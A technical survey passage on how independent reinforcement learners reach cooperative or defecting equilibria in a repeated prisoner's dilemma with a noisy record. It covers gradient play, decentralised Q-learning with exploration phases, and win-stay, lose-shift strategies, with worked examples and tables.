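| 0.05 | 0.765 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.733 | 78% | 15% |

The calculated shares are within two or three percentage points of the simulated ones at every error probability. With 1,000 trials each, chance alone would produce differences of about that size.

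The paper does not state its step size, but the simulation results also suggest that the steps were small. With very large steps, each probability jumps to 0 or 1. Two agents on opposite sides of the tipping point then swap sides at every step and never settle, so only pairs in which both agents start above it reach cooperation. The shares reaching cooperation would then be 22%, 35% and 45%, far below the simulated ones.

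Differences in step size between the agents also affect which starting points lead to cooperation. If one agent learns much more slowly than the other, the fast learner adapts fully before the slow one has moved, so the slow learner's starting point decides the outcome. At ε = 0.01, this would lower the share of starting points in the simulated range that lead to cooperation from 78% to 67%.

### Less favourable starting points

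The simulation's starting range favors cooperation. If x₁ and x₂ could start anywhere between 0 and 1, only 7% to 15% of pairs would reach cooperation (last column of the table). Better records and more patience can raise this share to at most 18%, because the tipping point falls only to √(1/2), about 0.71, as κ approaches 1.

These figures still assume that both agents begin by always defecting after a bad record. Let y₁ and y₂ be their probabilities of cooperating after one. With b = 2 and c = 1, agent 1's incentive to cooperate after a good record then has the sign of

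κ(x₂ − y₂)(2x₂ + y₁) − 1

A partner that often cooperates after a bad record (a high y₂) weakens this incentive, because a good record then changes the partner's behavior less. After a bad record, the incentive has the same sign as κ(x₂ − y₂)(2y₂ + x₁) − 1.

If all four probabilities start at or below 1/2, neither product can exceed 0.75. Every slope is then negative, so all four probabilities fall to zero. Two agents that begin by tossing a fair coin in every round, a natural starting point for learners with no prior knowledge, meet this condition. They learn to defect permanently whatever the discount factor, error probability or step size, even where cooperation is a strict equilibrium.

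The outcome also depends on the starting point in other learning problems. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, point out that local convergence results do not show which equilibrium learners will reach. They tested gradient play in the Stag Hunt, a one-shot game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who is likely enough to cooperate. As in the game with a record, a curve divides the square of starting probabilities into two basins, and 27% of the starting points on their grid led to cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that gradient learners with fuller records also often fail to cooperate. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, for a relative of Q-learning, the basin of a cooperative equilibrium covers between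 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting configurations under certain conditions on patience and exploration.

### Why no global guarantee applies

Stronger guarantees exist for Markov potential games. In these games, a single function of all the agents' policies, called the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's total payoff whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Agents that follow their own payoff gradients are therefore all climbing the same function, which rules out endless cycles. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that independent gradient learners in these games get within any chosen tolerance of an equilibrium from any starting point. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of steps needed by at most about 4 with exact gradients and at most about 64 with estimated ones.

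The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a potential, −(p + q), where p and q are the two agents' cooperation probabilities. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so when either agent changes its probability, its payoff changes by the same amount as the potential. The game with a record has the same payoffs in both states, so it has this potential in each state. But Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can have a potential in every state and still not be a Markov potential game, because actions also affect future states. A potential in each state would be enough if actions had no effect on the next state, which in this game happens only at ε = 1/2, where the agents learn to defect.

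Zhang, Ren and Li use this game as a counterexample. They change one agent's policy at a time, and after four changes both agents are back at their starting policies. If the game had a potential, the potential would also return to its starting value, so the four changes in payoff, each measured for the agent that switches, would add up to zero. The loop starts with agent 1 always defecting and agent 2 cooperating conditionally, and every match begins with a good record. The paper sets ε = 0, and the last column repeats the calculation at ε = 0.1. Both calculations use δ = 0.95.

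| Policy change | Gain to that agent, ε = 0 | Gain to that agent, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 switches to conditional cooperation | 18 | 6.3 |
| Agent 2 switches to always cooperating | 0 | −7.9 |
| Agent 1 switches to always defecting | 20 | 12.1 |
| Agent 2 switches back to conditional cooperation | 19 | 17.1 |
| Sum | 57 | 27.6 |

The paper states that all four changes raise the payoff of the agent that makes them. But at the paper's own parameter values, the second change doesn't affect agent 2's payoff. If the record is never wrong and agent 1 cooperates conditionally, the record never turns bad, so agent 2's policy for a bad record doesn't matter. The argument still works because the sum of the four payoff changes is positive. It also works at ε = 0.1, where the second change lowers agent 2's payoff, so the game in the simulation has no potential either.

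*Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) extends the analysis of gradient ascent to games that almost have a potential. An agent's change in payoff may differ from the change in the potential by at most α, and the guarantees weaken as α grows. The four changes above add up to 27.6 at ε = 0.1, so for any potential, at least one of them must differ from the change in the potential by at least a quarter of that, which makes α at least 6.9. An agent that switches from conditional cooperation to permanent defection loses less than that, only 6.3, so this game is too far from having a potential for these guarantees to be much use.

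In the simulation, learners that defect after a bad record and take small steps approach one of the two strict equilibria from every starting point off the boundary. They do not cycle, even though there is no potential. If there were one, the global theorems would show only that the learners approach some equilibrium, not which one.

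## Learning by decentralised Q-learning

The gradient learners in the simulation above knew the game and each other's current policies. Arslan and Yüksel designed their algorithm for agents that know neither and learn only from the record and their own actions and payoffs.

### Freezing the policies

The algorithm divides play into long exploration phases, and the agents change their policies only between phases. Each agent goes through the same four steps:

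1. It begins the phase with a baseline policy, one of the four that do not randomise. In each round it follows this policy with probability 1 − ρ, and with probability ρ it picks an action at random.
2. After each round it updates its table of Q-values by the usual Q-learning rule.
3. At the end of the phase it lists the policies that are best according to the table, within a small tolerance. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it.
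4. Otherwise it still keeps the baseline policy with probability λ, its inertia, and with probability 1 − λ it switches to a policy from the list.

Ordinary Q-learning can fail when both agents learn, because each agent's partner keeps changing its behaviour. Freezing the policies within each phase keeps that behaviour constant, including the rate of random moves, so each agent's Q-table ends up close to the true values if the phase is long enough.

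Even with freezing, both agents may switch at the end of a phase, so a reply can be out of date as soon as an agent adopts it. But freezing reduces learning to a much simpler process, in which two agents who know their best replies switch to them with some inertia. Arslan and Yüksel first analyse this idealised process and then show that the learners imitate it.

### Weakly acyclic games

A game is weakly acyclic if agents can reach an equilibrium from every pair of deterministic policies by switching one at a time, each from a policy that is not a best reply to one that is. Some sequences of switches may still cycle. Games in which all players have the same payoffs are weakly acyclic, and so is the game with a record, where two switches are always enough to reach an equilibrium.

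Inertia lets the agents find these sequences without agreeing on whose turn it is. Suppose κ is above the threshold, agent 1 cooperates conditionally and agent 2 always defects. Agent 1's best reply is to always defect, and agent 2's is to cooperate conditionally. Without inertia, both would switch after every phase and simply exchange policies. With inertia, one of them eventually switches alone, which brings the pair to an equilibrium.

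Arslan and Yüksel prove that their algorithm leads to equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game in which play can get from any state to any other. The theorem has three parts:

- If all phases are long enough, then after enough phases the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired.
- If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to 1.
- If they grow fast enough, the agents settle at one equilibrium and stay there forever, with probability 1.

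The exploration probability and the tolerance must both be positive but small. The tolerance must be below the smallest real difference in value between two actions, or an agent could mistake a worse policy for a best reply. At δ = 0.95, that difference is 1 when ε is 0.1 and 0.33 when ε is 0.2.

The proof relies on the fact that, from any starting point, the idealised process has some minimum chance of reaching an equilibrium within a fixed number of updates. In the game with a record and with inertia 1/2, this chance is at least 9/16 within two updates. The probability that the agents have not reached an equilibrium after ten updates is therefore less than 2%.

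### One chance in four

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, but in this game it follows from the best replies worked out earlier. When κ is above the threshold, an agent adopts conditional cooperation only if its partner already uses it, and defects permanently against any other policy.

| Starting pairs | Number of pairs | Chance of reaching cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
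| Both agents cooperate conditionally | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one does | 6 | 1/2 |
| Neither does | 9 | 0 |

In the middle row, the conditional cooperator would switch to defection and its partner would switch to conditional cooperation. If the partner switches first, they reach cooperation. If the conditional cooperator switches first, the partner has no conditional cooperator left to imitate, and both end up defecting. With equal inertia, each is equally likely to switch first. A uniformly random starting pair therefore reaches cooperation with probability (1 + 6 × 1/2)/16 = 1/4. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* gives the same figure for a version of the game with an error-free record.

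Unequal inertia changes the probability that a particular pair reaches cooperation, but not the average over the two ways of assigning the roles. If the conditional cooperator has inertia 0.9 and its partner 0.5, they reach cooperation with probability 5/6, since the cooperator usually waits long enough for the partner to join it. With the roles reversed, the probability is 1/6.

Once κ is above the threshold, greater patience or a better record does not improve these odds, though it does under gradient ascent. This is because an agent that switches outright to its best reply responds only to which policy is better, not to how much better it is. Below the threshold, all sixteen pairs lead to permanent defection.

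### The simulation

Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on this game with ρ = 0.1 and inertia 1/2. For each phase length, they started from all sixteen pairs of policies and let the agents update 1,000 times. They ran the idealised process alongside and recorded how often the agents were at an equilibrium and how often they had the same pair of policies as the idealised process.

| Rounds per phase | Time at an equilibrium | Agreement with the idealised process |
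| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| 50 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 68.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97.1% |

Short phases fail because the agents rarely try anything new. With ρ = 0.1, an agent departs from its baseline policy in only 5% of rounds, or once every two ten-round phases. When both agents always defect and ε = 0.1, the record is good in about a tenth of rounds, so even in a phase of 1,000 rounds an agent tries cooperating after a good record only about five times.

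With 1,000 rounds per phase, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium, but they matched the idealised process only 69% of the time. The idealised process reaches an equilibrium within a few updates and stays there, so for most of the remaining 31% the two must have been at different equilibria. If a learner misjudges its best reply even once before the pair reaches an equilibrium, the pair may settle at the other equilibrium and differ from the idealised process for the rest of the run. Matching the idealised process therefore takes much longer phases than reaching some equilibrium does.

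The gap also means that the simulation probably used a lower error probability than the 0.3 stated in the paper. At 0.3, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, so two processes that spend nearly all their time at an equilibrium could not differ 31% of the time.

The learners matched the idealised process 97.1% of the time, which is more often than accurate learning alone should produce. If the random draws for inertia were separate in the two processes, even perfect learners would match the idealised process only 81% of the time on average, because they would always match it from ten of the starting pairs but only half the time from the other six. The two processes presumably shared their random draws.

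Neither column measures how often the agents cooperated, which Arslan and Yüksel do not report. Time at an equilibrium includes time at permanent defection, and the learners can agree with the idealised process by defecting when it does. If the learners followed the idealised process exactly, a quarter of runs would end in conditional cooperation. At ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, two conditional cooperators both cooperate in about 33% of rounds, so mutual cooperation would occur in about one round in twelve across all runs.

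The longest phases also require a lot of play. A run with 50,000 rounds per phase lasts 50 million rounds. Matches average 20 rounds at δ = 0.95, so the agents would have to keep their policies fixed for about 2,500 matches before each update.

### Exploration as noise

Random moves have the same effect on a partner as errors in the record. An agent that acts at random with probability ρ takes the opposite of its intended action half of those times, or with probability ρ/2 overall. A conditional cooperator therefore cooperates with probability 1 − ρ/2 after a good record and ρ/2 after a bad one.

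This weakens its partner's incentive to cooperate in two ways. Cooperating now improves the next record only if the other agent also cooperates, which has probability 1 − ρ/2. And a good record is worth less, because it raises the other agent's chance of cooperating by only 1 − ρ instead of 1. To an agent that plans to cooperate conditionally, a good record is worth

(b(1 − ρ) − c)/(1 − κ(1 − ρ/2))

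more than a bad one. Cooperating costs c now and gains κ(1 − ρ/2) times this value, so it pays if

κ(1 − ρ/2)(1 − ρ) ≥ c/b

With benefit 2 and cost 1, the condition gives these limits:

| Exploration probability ρ | Smallest κ | Largest error probability at δ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.237 |
| 0.05 | 0.540 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.192 |
| 0.2 | 0.694 | 0.135 |
| 0.3 | 0.840 | 0.058 |

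Agents that explore may thus be unable to learn an equilibrium that exists. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, κ is 0.57 and conditional cooperation is an equilibrium. But learners with ρ = 0.1 will correctly find that defecting is the better reply to a conditional cooperator who explores as much as they do, so they will abandon cooperation even if they start with it. When ρ is above about 0.38, they do so at any discount factor and any error probability. Arslan and Yüksel's theorem avoids the problem by requiring ρ to be small enough, and the condition above gives the upper limit on ρ for this game.

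Exploration also breaks up cooperation the agents have already learned. With ρ = 0.1, two conditional cooperators see a good record in 36% of rounds at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% without exploration. A random defection by either agent can end a spell of cooperation, but a spell of defection ends only if both agents randomly cooperate in the same round or the record errs.

Q-learning assumes that the agent will stop exploring after its current action. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* replaces Q-learning with a rule that accounts for the agent's own future random moves. For the payoffs used here and an error-free record, the rule's condition for cooperation is δ(1 − ρ/4)(1 − ρ) ≥ 1/2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.570 at ρ = 0.1. The paper proves that learning with this rule leads to an equilibrium among exploring policies in weakly acyclic games, whatever the exploration probability.

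With other payoffs, agents can also be too patient for conditional cooperation to be an equilibrium. If the payoffs are 0.8 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the paper's formula at ρ = 0.2 gives an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.34 and 0.96. Above that range, an agent gains by cooperating even after a bad record, because its partner might randomly cooperate in the same round.

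### Random search by dissatisfied agents

Under the original algorithm, an agent whose policy is not a best reply can switch only to one that is, so nine of the sixteen starting pairs never lead to cooperation. Arslan and Yüksel also describe a second algorithm, in which each agent compares its baseline policy with one randomly chosen alternative and may adopt the alternative if it is better. This gives the agents more ways to reach cooperation. For example, if both agents always cooperate, one can gain by switching to conditional cooperation, because it then defects after a bad record without reducing its partner's future cooperation. The other agent's best reply is then to cooperate conditionally as well.

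Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, relax the rule further. On a satisficing path, an agent that is already playing a best reply keeps its policy, and any other agent may switch to any policy, even a worse one. They prove that in every two-player stochastic game there is such a path from any pair of stationary policies to an equilibrium, provided the agents may randomise. For symmetric games, they give a learning algorithm that keeps the exploration phases but searches a finite grid of randomised policies. In the game with a record, such learners could also settle near the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, which Arslan and Yüksel's four policies exclude.

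In *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to deterministic policies. They call a game generalised weakly acyclic if a satisficing path leads from every starting point to an equilibrium in deterministic policies. One of their examples is a game with three actions per player and one equilibrium, which gives each player a payoff of 9. From four other outcomes, best replies only lead round in a cycle, but a dissatisfied player can break out of it by experimenting.

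Not every game with a deterministic equilibrium qualifies, because a player who is indifferent between actions may stay satisfied with the wrong one and never switch. But a two-player game qualifies if it has at least one strict equilibrium. If both players are dissatisfied, they can switch to that equilibrium at the same time. If only one is dissatisfied, that player can switch to its part of the equilibrium. The other player's only best reply is then its own part, so it is either already playing it or becomes dissatisfied and can switch to it. The game with a record always qualifies, because permanent defection is a strict equilibrium at every κ.

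The learning algorithm needs only one change. After each phase, a dissatisfied agent has a fixed probability of redrawing its policy at random from all its deterministic policies, and otherwise keeps its current one. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove the same three convergence results for this version. They tested it on a game with 81 pairs of policies and one equilibrium, which a sequence of best replies is not guaranteed to reach. Over 300 phases of 30,000 rounds each, the learners were at the equilibrium more consistently in later phases.

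In the game with a record, random search makes cooperation reachable from every pair except permanent defection. The idealised version of this process reaches cooperation from a uniformly random starting pair with probability 0.31 when κ is above the threshold and the redraw probability is 1/2, as in that simulation. That probability falls to 0.25 if dissatisfied agents always redraw, and approaches 0.34 as redraws become rare. So random search helps somewhat, but permanent defection remains the more likely outcome.

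### Making cooperation more likely

Several extensions try to influence or explain which equilibrium the agents reach. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019), each agent compares its latest estimated payoff with the best from recent phases and experiments more if the latest falls short. In games where all agents rank the same outcome first, they spend nearly all their time at that outcome in the long run. This result does not apply to the game with a record, because each agent would most like to defect against a partner who always cooperates.

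*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* changes the size of the update instead. After each phase, an agent moves the Q-values that govern its behaviour only part of the way towards the newly learned ones, and its policy changes when the order of two values reverses. This happens sooner when the incentive to switch is stronger. When a conditional cooperator is paired with a permanent defector, the defector's incentive to switch is the margin against defecting, which is 2.17 at δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, while the cooperator's incentive to give up is 1. If updates are small and agents explore little, the defector usually switches first, and the pair reaches cooperation about three quarters of the time instead of half. At ε = 0.2 the margin is only 0.33, and the chance of cooperation falls below one quarter. With gradual updating, the accuracy of the record therefore affects which equilibrium the pair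 is more likely to reach. In the paper's simulations, with 2,000 runs per setting, the chance of reaching cooperation from such a mixed pair approached 1 as agents became more patient and explored less.

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) let each agent broadcast one bit, "content" or "discontent", after the agents try out a pair of policies. An agent may signal content only if its policy is close enough to a best reply, and it is more likely to do so the higher its payoff. Both agents can therefore signal content only at an approximate equilibrium, and they do so most often at the one with the highest combined payoff. The agents count how often they both signal content for each pair of policies and adopt the pair with the highest count.

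In the game with a record at δ = 0.95, two conditional cooperators each expect a total payoff of 10 if the first record is equally likely to be good or bad, while permanent defectors expect 0. Suppose each unit of lost payoff multiplies an agent's chance of signalling that it is content by 0.9. Both agents then signal that they are content 0.9⁻²⁰, or about 8, times as often under conditional cooperation as under permanent defection, and agents that explore for long enough will almost certainly choose conditional cooperation. The method requires a channel between the agents, and both must follow the signalling rule.

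Arslan and Yüksel's agents exchange no messages, but they still need some coordination because their phases must begin and end together. If one agent updates during the other's phase, the other's Q-values mix experience of two policies, which brings back part of the moving-target problem. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) points out that common exploration phases may be undesirable in a fully distributed system. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* cites a 2025 analysis by Yongacoglu and others of a version without synchronised updates.

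## Fuller records, and which equilibrium learners settle on

Arslan and Yüksel's record does not distinguish a lone defection from a joint one. If the state instead shows what each agent did in the last round, there are four states, and each agent has sixteen deterministic policies rather than four. An agent can then treat a round of mutual punishment differently from a round in which someone broke the cooperation.

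### Three equilibria with one round of memory

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, went through all sixteen policies and checked whether each is a best reply to itself when the record contains no errors. Three pass the test over a range of discount factors:

| Last round | Permanent defection | Cooperating only after mutual cooperation | Win-stay, lose-shift |
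| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only one cooperated | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Equilibrium if | any δ | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) |

Cooperating only after mutual cooperation is the strategy of conditional cooperation from the earlier sections. It does not use the extra detail in the fuller record, so its threshold is unchanged.

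Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its last action after a winning payoff (T or R) and switches after a losing one (P or S). It therefore cooperates if both agents chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise.

Tit-for-tat fails because a single defection sets off alternating retaliation, which gives each player only T + S over two rounds. A patient player would rather leave one defection unpunished and return to mutual cooperation, which gives 2R over two rounds. With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, T + S is 1 and 2R is 2.

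The condition for win-stay, lose-shift takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose both agents use it and both cooperated in the last round. If one of them now defects, it gets T instead of R. The actions no longer match, so both agents defect in the next round and get P instead of R. Those two defections do match, so both agents cooperate in the round after that, and play continues as if nothing had happened. The defector gains T − R now and loses R − P one round later. Defecting does not pay if

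δ(R − P) ≥ T − R

After a mismatch, both agents are supposed to defect. An agent that cooperates instead loses P − S immediately and creates another mismatch, which delays the return to cooperation by a round. Defecting after a mismatch is therefore always better, so the inequality above is the only condition.

With a benefit b and a cost c, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(b − c). Since the discount factor δ is below 1, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. The payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 have a benefit of exactly twice the cost, which puts the threshold at 1 and rules out win-stay, lose-shift. (The textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 have the same problem, because (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) is also 1.) A defector gains 1, then loses 1 in the single round of mutual defection that follows, and discounting makes the loss slightly smaller than the gain. Conditional cooperation survives at these payoffs because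 its punishment lasts longer.

If the benefit is three times the cost, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift falls to 1/2 and the one for conditional cooperation to 1/3.

### How win-stay, lose-shift repairs errors

The short punishment is an advantage when the record is unreliable. Suppose both agents cooperate but the record shows that one of them defected. Both see a mismatch and defect. Their actions now match, so they cooperate in the next round unless the record is wrong again. They lose one round of cooperation to the error. If an agent defects by mistake and the record is right, they lose two rounds, the one with the mistake and the next one, in which both defect.

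Let ε be the chance that the record is wrong about whether the two actions matched. Two agents that see the same record and both use win-stay, lose-shift always choose the same action, so they cooperate exactly when the record is right, and their long-run share of cooperation is 1 − ε. For conditional cooperators with Arslan and Yüksel's record, the long-run share is one half, however small ε is.

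The incentive condition also stays simple. Whatever the record shows now, the agents' next actions will match, so the current record has no effect on later ones. A report of matching actions is therefore worth only R − P more than a report of a mismatch, compared with (R − P)/(1 − κ) for a good record under conditional cooperation. A lone defection lowers the chance of a matching report by 1 − 2ε. The condition becomes

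κ = δ(1 − 2ε) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

A fuller record can make conditional cooperators cooperate less. Suppose the record reports the two actions separately and gets each one wrong with probability 0.1. After mutual cooperation, at least one report is wrong 19% of the time, and conditional cooperators then start to defect. They resume cooperating only if both reports are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. In the long run they cooperate in 0.01/(0.01 + 0.19), or 5%, of rounds. Agents that use win-stay, lose-shift cooperate whenever the two reports match, which is 82% of rounds. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, both policies are equilibria at δ = 0.95, so whether the agents cooperate in 5% or 82% of rounds depends on which policy they learn.

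Win-stay, lose-shift can work with a two-valued record instead of four states if the record shows whether the agents' actions matched. The agents cannot tell from Arslan and Yüksel's record that a round of punishment is over.

### Self-play and fading exploration

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift. The agents see both actions from the last round without error and share a single Q-table, so each plays against a copy of itself.

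The proof requires some of the table's entries to start optimistically high. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and δ = 0.6, permanent defection is worth 0 and permanent cooperation is worth 5. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth about 1.88. The entry for cooperating must then start between 0 and 1.88 after mutual defection, and between 1.88 and 5 after mutual cooperation. In every state, the entry for defecting must start above the entry for cooperating, so both agents begin by defecting. The entry for defecting after mutual defection must also start below the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

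Without exploration and with small steps, learning then goes through three phases. While both agents defect, they earn 0, and the entry for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 0. When it drops below the entry for cooperating in that state, both agents cooperate. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting. Alternating pulls the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation down towards 1.88. Once it falls below the entry for cooperating in that state, the agents cooperate in every round.

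This result depends largely on the shared table. Because of it, both agents switch to cooperating in the same round, so neither ever cooperates alone, which would earn it −1, or defects alone. The version without exploration therefore never tests whether cooperation holds up when an agent can gain by defecting alone, which is the central problem in a prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore a little, which do sometimes defect alone, and they see similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks in place of the table. But the theorems still cover only agents that share what they learn. Two agents with separate tables may well switch at different times, and the first to cooperate would get −1 while the other still defects.

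Another objection is that agents may keep cooperating simply because they have stopped learning. Many simulations of Q-learning reduce the exploration rate to zero over time. Once it is near zero, agents no longer try the defections that might turn out to be better replies. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin that identifies fading exploration as a key driver of cooperation among pricing algorithms. On that view, an apparent scheme of rewards and punishments may be an artefact of the learning process.

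### Learners that never stop exploring

Meylahn and Schäfer respond by keeping both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant. They also give a practical reason: an algorithm in a changing market has to keep exploring to notice the changes. Each of their two agents has its own Q-table and sees both agents' actions from the last round.

These agents never settle on an equilibrium, because a run of unlucky experiments can always reverse the order of two Q-values and change a policy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time that the agents spend on each pair of policies. They prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair in which each policy is a best reply to something. They conjecture, without a full proof, that the shares of time converge to values that do not depend on where the agents started.

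The paper predicts which policies the agents will follow most of the time by comparing how hard it is to dislodge each equilibrium. An agent abandons its policy when the Q-values of two actions change order in some state. This is most likely in the state where the two values are closest, so the smallest gap across states serves as a measure of stability.

With a benefit b and a cost c, the gaps are easy to work out. As before, an agent acts at random with probability ρ. Under permanent defection, cooperating costs c and gains nothing later, so the gap is c in every state. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the weak spot is the state after matching actions. Defecting there saves c but lowers the chance that the actions match again by 1 − ρ. A match is worth b(1 − ρ) − c in the next round, because it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by 1 − ρ and commits the agent itself to paying c. The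 gap is therefore

δ(1 − ρ)[b(1 − ρ) − c] − c

Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation takes up most of the time when this gap is larger than c, that is, when

δ(1 − ρ)[b(1 − ρ) − c] > 2c

Even with very little exploration, this requires a benefit of more than three times the cost. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for some discount factors once the benefit is more than twice the cost, so when the benefit is between two and three times the cost, it can be an equilibrium but learners should settle on defection. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, the condition holds for δ above 0.67 when exploration is negligible, for δ above 0.85 when ρ is 0.1, and for no δ when ρ is 0.2. With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, the left side stays below 1, short of the required 2.

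They tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They measured accuracy with the macro F1 score. For each of the two outcomes, this score combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that were correctly predicted, then averages the two results. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The stability boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

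That figure depends on what counts as cooperation, and it comes from sorting the agents' policies into cooperative and uncooperative ones. When Meylahn and Schäfer looked at actions instead, the boundary predicted very well whether mutual defection would fill more than half of all rounds (a score of about 0.95), but was much worse at predicting whether mutual cooperation would (between 0.6 and 0.7). Near the boundary, one agent often cooperates while the other defects.

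Conditional cooperation hardly ever appeared in these simulations, even at payoffs where it is an equilibrium. Constant exploration kept disrupting it, as it did with the two-valued record.

The boundary is a heuristic that doesn't account for the size of fluctuations in the Q-values. It also describes long-run behavior, and although constant exploration eventually removes the dependence on starting values, this can take a very long time. Meylahn and Schäfer restricted the main test to learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 and discount factors of at most 0.85, because with slower learning or more patience the starting values often still mattered after 200 million rounds. With both rates at 0.025, the score fell to 0.82.

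Q-learners find win-stay, lose-shift more easily when the payoffs are more favourable. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with payoffs equivalent to a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.2, in which agents explore in 1% of rounds. The agents sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift if they learned slowly and valued the future highly. At those payoffs, Meylahn and Schäfer's condition is only that δ exceeds about 0.41.

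### Exploring less when things go well

In Meylahn and Schäfer's model, an agent explores at the same rate whatever its payoff. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, let the rate depend on the payoff, and this is enough to determine which equilibrium the learners settle on.

Their agents learn about each other explicitly. Each holds a belief about how the other acts in every state and plays an approximate best reply to it, with a little randomness. As in Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, the agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase. Afterwards each agent may test its belief against what it observed:

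- If the data contradict the belief, the agent draws a new belief at random.
- If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but with a small probability it explores by drawing a new one anyway. This probability is ξ raised to the power f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the total payoff that the agent expects, and f is an increasing function.

Since ξ is below 1, an agent with a higher payoff explores less. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and f(V) is 2 plus the expected payoff per round. Under permanent defection, each agent explores with probability 0.0001. Under conditional cooperation with a payoff of 0.6 per round, the probability is about 16 times smaller. The ratio of the first probability to the second grows without limit as ξ approaches 0.

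Wang and Wu look for the stochastically stable states, those in which the agents still spend a positive share of their time as exploration and testing errors become vanishingly rare. They prove that these states are approximate equilibria and that, if all agents use the same f, they are the ones with the highest minimum payoff. The minimum matters because one agent can upset an equilibrium alone. When it draws a new belief and changes its policy, the other agent's belief can become wrong too, and the pair can then end up in any state. The agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to start this, so an equilibrium lasts longer when that agent's payoff is higher.

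In the game with a two-valued record, this criterion favours conditional cooperation over permanent defection. It also counts against the lopsided equilibria that the folk theorems allow. For example, it favours a pattern that gives both agents a payoff of 1 over one that gives one agent 4/3 and the other 1/3.

If the agents use different functions f, the result favours the agent that explores more at a given payoff. Wang and Wu present this as a way to steer the outcome. It is also a weakness when agents are self-interested, because each designer has a reason to make their agent explore more.

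The agents can also respond to the last L public signals instead of only the latest one. Increasing L never lowers the minimum payoff that learning selects, as long as the other learning parameters stay the same. Agents that remember one more signal can ignore it, so every equilibrium with the shorter memory is still available, and the best equilibrium in the larger set cannot be worse. This result applies to the payoffs that agents expect given their beliefs. Actual payoffs can fall slightly, by an amount that depends on how inaccurate the tests allow those beliefs to be.

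The improvement can be zero, but in the game with a record it is sometimes positive. At ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.95, conditional cooperation based on the latest record is not an equilibrium. If the agents instead cooperate only after three good records in a row, a single bad record leads to a long spell of defection, which ends only after three consecutive false reports of cooperation. A lone defection reduces future payoff by about 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it gains, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If the agents require only two good records in a row, the reduction is about 0.95, slightly less than the gain. From a good start, the agents who require three earn only about 0.19 per round, but permanent defection would give them nothing.

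The selection result requires strong assumptions. Agents must know their payoffs and how states and signals depend on actions, and their signals must be informative enough to tell any two policies of the other agent apart. Errors in their tests must be rarer than all agents exploring at once, which requires long phases, and the agents must start and end these phases together. With longer recall, they must also restart the game repeatedly within a phase to collect enough data on its opening rounds. Stochastic stability also describes a limit in which exploration almost disappears, and the rarer exploration is, the longer the agents can remain stuck in a worse equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel's learners need much less information, but their algorithm does not favour the better equilibrium.

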